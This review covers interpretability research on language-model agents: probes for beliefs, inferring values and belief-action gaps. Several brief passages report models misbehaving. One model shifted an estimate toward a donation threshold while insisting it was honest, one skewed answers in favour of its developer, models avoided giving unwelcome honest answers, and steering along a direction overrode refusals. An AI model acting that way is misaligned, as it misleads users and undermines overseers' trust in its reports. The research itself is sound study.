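In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The conclusion followed in half of the cases, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, and the model's own output scores did nearly as well, at 0.89. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to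 81%. The required margin was chosen using other problems, so the gain didn't come just from fitting the test.

Sobotka and colleagues don't report a correction of this kind. Their results are good evidence that a model's stated belief can understate what it could have reported, but they don't show how much of the difference only a probe could recover.

Asking a model what it believes can also change the belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model may work out an answer only when asked. A correct stated belief therefore doesn't show that the model had the answer when it acted.

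### Where the decoded beliefs go wrong

The decoded beliefs became less accurate when the agent had to combine several inferences. In one experiment, the agent had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced in a matrix game, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the prompt gives for each type | What the agent has to do | Accuracy of the decoded belief |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy | Match the opponent's moves to a strategy | Above 75% for the larger models |
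| Separate strategies for red and blue rounds | Match the moves for each colour and combine the results | Below 65% |
| A table of payoffs | Calculate each type's equilibrium strategy, then match the moves | No clear recovery, and sometimes near 50% |

A more flexible probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so the linear probe wasn't simply missing information in a more complicated form.

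Weaker evidence may explain part of the low accuracy with payoff tables. In the paper's sample prompt with strategies, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. In the sample prompt with payoffs, the equilibrium strategies are about 51% and 70%, which are harder to tell apart. After 15 rounds, an ideal observer would name the right type about 92% of the time in the first example but only 78% in the second.

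Weak evidence is less likely to explain the drop that occurred with coloured rounds, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, did better on coloured rounds than on uncoloured ones. The extra strategies apparently made the types easier to distinguish for a model that could work through the steps.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that some of the opponent's past moves were easier to read from Llama's activations than others. In round 15, they trained a separate probe for each earlier move. Probes for the first and latest moves reached near-perfect accuracy after about 20 passes over the training data, while those for moves from the middle of the game took the longest. They compare this with people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list, and warn that an opponent could exploit it. That is plausible, but the experiment measured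 how easily a probe learns to read a move, not how much weight the agent gives that move when it judges the opponent.

A third weakness is that the beliefs respond less and less to new evidence. Let $b_t(z)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to type $z$ after round $t$, and let $\pi_z(a_t)$ be the probability that this type would make the move $a_t$ that the opponent just made. Bayes' rule requires

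$$\log\frac{b_t(2)}{b_t(1)}-\log\frac{b_{t-1}(2)}{b_{t-1}(1)}=\log\frac{\pi_2(a_t)}{\pi_1(a_t)}$$

If type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time, seeing an A should multiply the odds of type 2 by $0.63/0.28=2.25$, whether in round 2 or round 20.

Sobotka and colleagues measured how well the actual belief changes correlated with the correct ones. For decoded beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two games. When Llama played the matrix games, the changes were about the right size early on but later became too small.

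The linear probe may exaggerate this drift. If the activations contain the share of A moves so far, the output of a probe that relies on it will barely change late in the game, because each new move changes the share by less than the one before. The network might still combine the share with the number of rounds to get the right answer. But a weakness in the probe can't explain why the stated beliefs drifted too, even those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though more slowly.

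Models can keep track over a long sequence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by random processes with hidden states. Near the end of the sequences, linear probes at the best layer recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those that fitted the new belief. These models had thousands of letters to learn the process from, whereas Sobotka's players had at most a few dozen moves.

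### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

The main objection to all these decoded beliefs is that the probe may have computed them instead of the agent. A probe is trained on correct answers, so it might learn to calculate the opponent's strategy from past moves encoded in the agent's activations.

Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of linear model on the raw inputs: the moves and payoffs of every round, the payoff table, the round number and any strategies in the prompt. They ran this test only for Llama in the matrix games. For the opponent's strategy, the raw-input model was nearly as accurate as the probe. This isn't surprising, since the strategy is roughly the share of rounds in which the opponent played A, which a linear model can approximate. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the raw-input model did no better than chance, while the probe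 did much better.

Finding the equilibrium or the type requires multiplying or dividing the inputs by each other, which a linear model can't do. The network must therefore have computed at least part of the answer before the probe read its activations, though the probe could have combined partial results to get the rest. Even a network with random weights transforms its inputs in complicated ways, and probes can extract a good deal from such networks, as Belinkov reports in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Running the probe on an untrained copy of Llama would show how much of the probe's success comes from transformations that don't depend on training.

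*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures more directly what the activations add. One probe receives only the baseline information, such as the raw inputs, and another receives the baseline plus the activations. The difference between their scores is the usable information that the activations contain beyond the baseline.

Another possibility is that a probe memorises its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They were studying probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always have label 17. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus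 the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising words. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

In an agent's run, the shortcut a probe is most likely to use may be the step number, because late steps often differ from early ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from states at different positions in a model's reasoning. It adapts the control to this problem by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn the success rate at each position but not which states succeed.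 The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same shuffle would be a useful check on the probes that Zheng and colleagues trained to find decisive errors.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. A control task can't detect a probe that calculates the real answer from clues, because the task's random labels can't be calculated that way. The control score also depends on the model being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it fell substantially when the researchers probed a model with random weights instead of a trained one.

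The raw-input comparison is the more relevant control for Sobotka's probes. It supports the claim that Llama had partly worked out the equilibrium and the opponent's type, but provides little support for the claim that Llama had worked out the opponent's strategy.

### Good beliefs and bad play

That weakness matters because the best-known result about actions depends on the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues took the decoded strategy $\hat b$ in 1,000 matrix games and calculated the action with the highest expected payoff:

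$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{a'}\hat b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

Here $u(a,a')$ is the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the opponent plays $a'$. Playing $a^*$ would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games for each of the three models.

The 95% figure makes the models' play look worse than it was, because the calculation compares $a^*$ with the probabilities the model gave to A and B. If a model gave the better action a 99% probability, switching to 100% would still count as an improvement.

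Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, which is what it would have achieved by choosing the better action in about 67% of equally important games. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

Llama did play badly, but this can be shown without its activations, because a simple count of the opponent's moves would have supported almost the same payoffs. In about half of games with payoffs drawn at random like these, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so a player doesn't need a belief about the opponent to choose it.

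The result suggests that ignorance of the opponent's strategy wasn't the main problem, but several other faults remain possible. Llama may have misread the payoff table, which would be a representation error about a different fact. It may have miscalculated the expected payoffs, which would be a valuation error. Or it may have valued the actions correctly but still chosen the worse one.

Some of the failure does seem to come from action selection. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was A, but a much lower probability when it was B. It still favored the letter A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias, though it didn't consistently raise the models' payoffs.

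Steering gave a weak result. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, then checked whether the agent's choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. The choices moved closer in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss was close to chance. The models may make little use of the belief, or the probe's direction may differ from the one they use. Sobotka and colleagues argue that in either case the models failed to use accurate information that was readily available.

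The prompts also made the three models answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did much better in the same kind of game. Acting on its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### Comparing stated and decoded beliefs

An auditor who has both a stated and a decoded belief about the same fact can use them to decide where to look next:

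| Stated belief | Decoded belief | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The agent represented this fact correctly. If it acted badly, suspect valuation, action selection or another fact. | Does the action fit the belief? |
| Wrong | Right | The information was available, but the agent failed to report it or picked the wrong item from its context. | Does the action fit the stated belief or the decoded one? |
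| Right | Wrong | The probe is unsuitable, or the agent worked out the fact only when asked. | Does the probe succeed when the agent clearly has the fact? |
| Wrong | Wrong | A representation failure is likely. | Did the prompt contain enough information? |

When a model says something wrong but a probe decodes the correct belief, the failure can still be in the representation stage. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models conversations in which a user changed a preference several times, then asked for the current one. When the models answered with an old preference, a probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3 to 6% with shuffled labels. The models' attention favoured the old values, and redirecting it corrected most of these errors. An agent that books a trip using an outdated preference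 in this way has acted on a wrong picture even though the right one was available.

The wrong answers in a set of runs may be a mixture of both kinds. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of words and asked which word went with a given partner. When a model answered wrongly, a probe found the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. When the researchers kept the pairs fixed and changed only the question, the probe's answer usually changed to match in most models, so it was reading more than which words were present. But in about two thirds of the errors, the probe was wrong as well.

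The table is more reliable for a large group of similar runs than for a single failure, because a probe that chooses between two answers will be right half the time even if the activations contain nothing useful. To check one failed booking, an auditor could change the fact in the customer's message, run the agent again and see whether the decoded belief changes too.

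## Can an agent's valuation be measured apart from its choices?

An agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its values, so choices alone don't reveal either. Suppose two agents are deciding whether to take an umbrella. One thinks the chance of rain is 90% and counts getting wet as a loss of 2, so its expected loss from going without the umbrella is $0.9\times2=1.8$. The other thinks the chance is 10% but counts getting wet as a loss of 18, so its expected loss is $0.1\times18$, which is also 1.8. Both will take the umbrella if they count carrying it as a loss of less than 1.8, and leave it at home if they count it as more.

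Watching more of these choices won't tell the two agents apart, but changing their beliefs might. If both learn that the chance of rain is 50%, the expected loss becomes 1 for the first agent and 9 for the second. If carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1.5, only the second agent will take it. This works only if the agents accept the new figure and it changes nothing else about how they choose.

The same problem comes up when the flight agent buys a nonrefundable ticket. The agent may believe that the customer's plans are firm, or it may give little weight to the customer's money.

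### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward function it seems to pursue. To do this, a researcher has to assume something about how well the agent pursues it. A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

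If $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if it is large, the agent nearly always takes the action it values most. This method treats occasional mistakes as noise. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem because they look like preferences. If an agent always books the first flight on the page through carelessness, someone using this method will conclude that the agent prefers whatever is listed first.

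Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough without an assumption about how the agent errs. They wrote about inferring human values, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can't work out which pair produced it. If the flight agent always books the cheapest flight, for example, each of these pairs fits:

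| What the agent values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Cheap flights | It picks the action with the highest reward |
| Expensive flights | It picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule to book the cheapest flight |

All three pairs predict the same booking in every situation. The second and third seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code produce any of the three pairs, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of that policy can be. A realistic account of a person, with real goals and particular biases, takes a longer program. A program of about the same length can describe the person as wanting the exact opposite and systematically failing to get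 it.

This part of the argument is less formal than the first, because program length depends on the programming language. But it means a researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which behaviour counts as a mistake, and has to bring in some judgement from elsewhere.

In practice, researchers choose assumptions and check how well the resulting model predicts. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) assumed noisy rationality. As in their earlier test of stated beliefs, they asked four language models separately for the probability $p$ that a patient was ill and for a decision to call the patient ill, call the patient healthy, or defer. They then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions. Calling a patient ill has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and calling the patient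 healthy has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. If a model switches from "healthy" to "ill" at a probability of 20%, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

The fitted costs reproduced 61 to 82% of each model's decisions, while the models' own descriptions of their costs reproduced only 24 to 60%. The comparison is biased towards the fitted costs because they were fitted to the same decisions they had to reproduce. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, so a rule of always deferring would also have scored well.

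Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the correct probability of illness, the equivalent of telling the umbrella agents the true chance of rain. The models then deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. Predictions that updated the beliefs but kept the fitted costs the same had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. When the costs were refitted to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. The information was meant to change only a belief, but it apparently also changed the valuation, or at least how the models turned beliefs into decisions.

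Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) allow for more kinds of error in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play games in which contributing to a common fund costs the player but helps its partner. A player who contributes little may be selfish, may look only one round ahead, or may give little weight to later rounds. The researchers estimated preferences together with five tendencies: how closely the player's choices follow its values, how much weight it gives to later rounds, how often it plans only one step ahead, how often it repeats its last move, and how often it chooses at random. They also told the players exactly how their partner would behave, so wrong guesses about the partner should matter less.

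Even this model can't fully separate valuation from action selection. Abels and colleagues point out that a low $\beta$ can mean either that the agent evaluated its options badly or that it evaluated them well but selected inconsistently.

### Lowering the worth of a result

Research on animal learning offers a more direct test. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the classic experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and gives the rat the lever again. A rat that presses because it wants the food should immediately press less, while a rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing. The experimenter withholds food during the test because otherwise the rat could learn from the new results that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

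The two kinds of control correspond to two ways of calculating a value. A goal-directed agent works out the value from the results it expects,

$$Q(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to result $o$, and $U(o)$ is what that result is worth now. If the worth of the food drops from 10 to 0, the value of pressing drops with it. A habitual agent stores one number for pressing the lever, as in Q-learning. That number stays at 10 until new experience lowers it.

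Some experimenters devalue the food by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that after devaluation, extensively trained animals often keep doing what used to bring the food. When researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, the animals' actions remained sensitive to the change in the food's value.

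Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent plans ahead. The agent could store how often each action eventually leads to each result and multiply those frequencies by the results' current worth, without a model of the steps in between. An experimenter can detect this by changing which states lead to which results, because the stored frequencies will then be out of date.

A developer could devalue the saving for the flight agent by adding a message that the customer's employer pays any fare in full and doesn't mind the price. If the agent still books the cheaper San Francisco flight in most reruns, its preference for low fares doesn't depend on what the saving is worth to the customer. The developer should first check that the agent took in the message, because otherwise a representation error would look like a habit.

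The test doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because a policy already includes what the agent would do after the change. It assumes that the experimenter changed only the outcome's value. That assumption is reasonable for a rat that has just been ill, but harder to defend for a language model that has only read a sentence.

Training text contains many descriptions of how people react to events, so a language model can produce the expected reaction by continuing the text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses this problem for experiments that use AI agents to study human psychiatric processes, and it would also affect a devaluation test on a language model. The paper gives more weight to changes that come from the results of the agent's own actions, with no text describing the change, and recommends comparing the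 agent with an identical copy that lacks that history.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran something close to a devaluation test on two open models. They added instructions such as "you adore cheese", or the opposite, and the models' choices among tasks involving cheese shifted immediately, without further training, which wouldn't happen if those choices were purely fixed habits. However, the instructions stated the new preference, so the models may just have been following them. A stronger test would change a fact so that cheese became less useful, and leave the model to draw the conclusion.

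### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

If a network computes values, researchers might be able to read them from its activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for two quantities in models solving mathematics problems: the model's chance of reaching the right answer, and how that chance changes as the model reasons.

For the first, they trained a probe with one hidden layer on the activations at one layer of the model. The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $V(s_t)$ is the probe's prediction after the model has written $t$ tokens of an answer that is $T$ tokens long. The temporal-difference error is

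$$\delta_t=\begin{cases}r-V(s_T) & \text{if } t=T+1\\[2pt] \gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training minimizes the squares of these errors, which pulls the last prediction toward the real result and each earlier prediction toward the next one. These errors work like the prediction error in Q-learning, except that the only reward comes at the end and the probe scores the state rather than each possible action.

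Xu and colleagues then removed inputs from the probe, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, where a "neuron" is one number in the list that the model carries from layer to layer.

Before the model starts to write, the value neurons predict only modestly well, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the neurons on both benchmarks. The 0.67 may be slightly too high, because Xu and colleagues report it at the best amount of pruning. By the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

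To find "dopamine neurons" in the model, named after the brain cells that signal prediction errors, the researchers split each answer into paragraphs. They had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. If 40% of attempts succeed when they start just before a paragraph and 80% succeed when they start just after it, the prediction error is +0.4 with $\gamma=1$. The researchers trained a second probe to predict these errors and again found that a small share of the inputs was enough. In one example, a single neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

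The experiment used only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction, in both training and testing. The result therefore covers only large jumps and drops, and a probe that only told good paragraphs from bad ones could do fairly well. Still, when the dopamine probe chose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved an average of 72.3% of problems, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

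The most dramatic result comes from switching neurons off. Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They did this separately for layers 2 to 5:

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Those most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
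| Those with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Those chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that also considers the size of activations | 65.8% |

The effect varied a lot by layer. Removing the value neurons of layer 2 reduced accuracy to 37.0%, and removing those of layer 5 reduced it to 1.2%.

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered the model's scores on two other reasoning benchmarks, from 93.0% to 52.8% and from 82.2% to 66.2%. Its scores on two tests of factual recall barely changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically linked to reward.

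The paper is more cautious about causation than its abstract, which refers to "causal evidence". It calls the experiments preliminary and names two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with the ones that carry unusually large activations, and setting such neurons to zero could disrupt the whole computation, whatever they represent.

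Answer length could also explain the difference between reasoning and recall. A mathematics answer runs to many steps, so a small disturbance at each one can ruin it, while a factual answer is often a few words. The recall tests also covered only layer 2, where the damage was smallest. Removing the value neurons of layer 5 might well have destroyed recall too.

### The chance of success and what an agent prefers

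Even if the causal claim holds, these neurons track how likely the model is to answer correctly. That likelihood is a value in the technical sense, because Xu and colleagues defined the reward as a correct answer. But a model can accurately predict its own success without preferring to succeed, just as a student can know that an exam is going badly and not care about the grade.

The forecast also gives one number for the whole situation, while an agent choosing between the Seattle and San Francisco flights needs some way of comparing them. A value neuron might show that the booking will probably fail the airline benchmark, but not that the agent prefers to save the customer $80.

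Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences more directly. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, let each model choose which one to complete, and calculated a utility for every task from these choices. They then showed the model each task alone, recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from them. The model had no other task to compare with, so the probe relied on information that was present before any choice between two tasks.

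On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For topics the probe hadn't trained on, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model did worse, so the subject of the task explains only part of the result.

The probe's output also changed with the role the model was playing. When Gemma acted as its usual assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. The comparison probe on the text encoder still scored harmful tasks lower, even though its input included the same prompt.

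Steering gave strong evidence that Gemma uses this direction or something close to it. The researchers added the direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. As they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They found no comparable steering effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted better there.

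It's less clear what the direction represents, because it also separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it can override the model's refusal of harmful requests. It may encode something like general approval, which includes the worth of a task. The method could still help with the flight agent. If a probe trained on travel choices consistently scored the Seattle flight higher, and the agent still booked San Francisco, the failure would most likely be in action selection.

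### Do measured preferences predict actions?

Most studies of language models' preferences ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, without giving it either one. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models chose between short and long versions of tasks. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious. In another test, they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

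The same choice can result from different preferences or different expectations. A model may choose to sort the shorter of two lists because it dislikes sorting, or because it expects to make mistakes on the longer one. Asking it to predict its accuracy on both lists would help distinguish these explanations.

The answers a model is allowed to give can change how well its stated values match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the choices they made in dilemmas. The two correlated much more strongly when models could give neutral answers about their values, because this removed weak preferences. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, they often did, and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

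A consistent set of preferences may also have little effect on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared texts written for a high-ranked outcome with texts written for a low-ranked one:

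| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for more effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The appeals for effort show that the models could write better texts and that the judges could tell. So the lack of an effect in the first row is fairly convincing for these tasks. In the last row, however, the models did worse work for a harmful cause. They may treat harm differently from other things they rank low, perhaps because they were trained to avoid it.

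*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models' preferences predict their behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, preferences predicted which donations models recommended and what they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. Several models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The transfer finding seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but a transfer delivers the outcome directly, while a better essay only improves the odds of winning a competition.

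Abels and colleagues compared play in their three games with preferences from 15 choice tests, ten established and five of their own design. The test results didn't consistently predict how the AI models played, but a model of the player fitted in one game helped predict its choices in the others. Abels and colleagues suggest that the games capture preferences that the tests miss. However, part of the advantage may come from the errors fitted in the player model, because games can reveal habits that one-off choices can't, such as repeating the last move or planning only one step ahead.

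A model's values can also distort the beliefs it reports. Betley and colleagues asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer on that question.

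Asking the agent about the weather may not settle the umbrella case, because an agent that gives great weight to staying dry may report a higher chance of rain. Some of its valuation will then look like a mistaken belief. Yamin and colleagues checked for this by stating different costs when they asked for the probability of illness, and their fitted costs hardly changed. The flight agent would need a similar check, in which an evaluator asks it how likely the customer is to cancel, once with a large price difference between the tickets and once with none.

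## Why does a correct belief sometimes fail to reach the action?

To show that an agent's decision failed between its assessment and its choice, a researcher has to know both what the agent believed and what it valued. Most evidence for such failures covers only part of this. Deb and Krishnan graded what their stock-ordering agents believed, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* decoded beliefs about an opponent, but neither estimated what the agent itself valued.

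In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated both beliefs and values for the same agent. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid world drawn in text. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The main data are 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

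### Splitting the loss in two

Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to state $s$, and $v(s,a)$ the value it places on the result of action $a$ in that state. The expected value of an action is then $V(a)=\sum_s q(s)\,v(s,a)$. In any one state, the regret of an action is how much less it is worth than the best action there. Averaging over the belief gives the expected regret of the action $a$ that the agent took:

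$$\Delta=\sum_s q(s)\left[\max_{a'}v(s,a')-v(s,a)\right]=\sum_s q(s)\max_{a'}v(s,a')-V(a)$$

Adding and subtracting the value of the best single action under this belief, $\max_{a'}V(a')$, splits the regret into two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\max_{a'}V(a')-V(a)}_{R}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\max_{a'}v(s,a')-\max_{a'}V(a')}_{I}$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value lost because the agent didn't take the best action given its own belief and values. $I$ is the value of perfect information, the average amount the agent would gain by learning the true state before choosing. $I$ doesn't depend on the action taken, so even an agent that always took the best action given its belief and values would have this loss.

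For example, suppose the flight agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer's plans are firm. Action $a$ is to buy a nonrefundable ticket, and action $b$ is to buy a refundable one:

| | Plans are firm (70%) | Plans may change (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Action $b$ | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

The agent picks $b$. Under its belief, $a$ was slightly better, so $R=0.7-0.6=0.1$. Knowing the customer's plans would have been worth much more, since $I=1.3-0.7=0.6$. The total regret is 0.7, mostly from uncertainty. Asking the customer would help this agent more than making it follow its values more strictly.

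The split between selection and uncertainty is only as accurate as the estimate of the agent's belief. Suppose the agent was certain that the plans were firm, and the 30% doubt came from the probe. Then buying the refundable ticket was purely an error of selection, with $R=1$ and $I=0$. The agent's choice and values are the same in both cases, but the probe's false doubt shifts most of the blame from selection to uncertainty.

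### What changed when the agent reasoned

Okcu and colleagues read the beliefs with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. For the values, they used inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each state a value, calculated as a weighted sum of activations, and chose the weights so that the formula for a noisily rational agent predicted the model's moves as well as possible. They did all this twice, once for moves that the model had to name straight after the prompt and once for moves it made after reasoning. These are the averages over all decisions:

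| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |

$R$'s share of the regret fell from 69% before reasoning to 46% after. But the decoded state became less precise, with the probe's best guess within one cell of the agent's true position 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

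The ticket example suggests another explanation, which is that the probe became blurrier. That can lower $R$ and raise $I$ even when the agent's beliefs, values and choices stay the same. The agent could see the whole grid, so some of the uncertainty probably came from the probe. On 15 of the states, the model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while probes got only 73% right for walls on the left. At the end of its reasoning, the model may need only the word for the next move, so its position may be harder to read at that point. Okcu and colleagues could avoid this problem by calculating the regret at the true state, which they know.

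The estimated values are an even weaker part of the calculation. On states outside the training data, the value model predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, with four moves to choose from. $R$ counts every departure from these estimates as a loss, so if they are wrong, $R$ will be large even for an agent that follows its real values perfectly. The fit was better after reasoning, so $R$ would probably have fallen even if the agent had followed its real values no more closely than before.

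A simpler model might have predicted the moves better. In a subset of the runs, Okcu and colleagues checked the agent's preferred move at many points during its reasoning, and 77% of the time that move lay on a shortest path to the next target. A model that always guessed a shortest-path move would therefore probably be right more than 45% of the time, even allowing for ties. So the fitted values may not describe what the agent was pursuing, and the fall in $R$ is weak evidence that reasoning helped the agent act on its beliefs.

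### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also measured how the choice developed during reasoning, without using probes or fitted values. For 1,276 decisions, they cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points each, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move. They define the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes.

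The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. On average, the preferred move changed six times before it settled. Even when the preferred move had a probability above 90%, it later changed 9% of the time. Researchers therefore identify a commitment point afterwards, from the whole trace. It doesn't show that the model's choice was already final at that moment.

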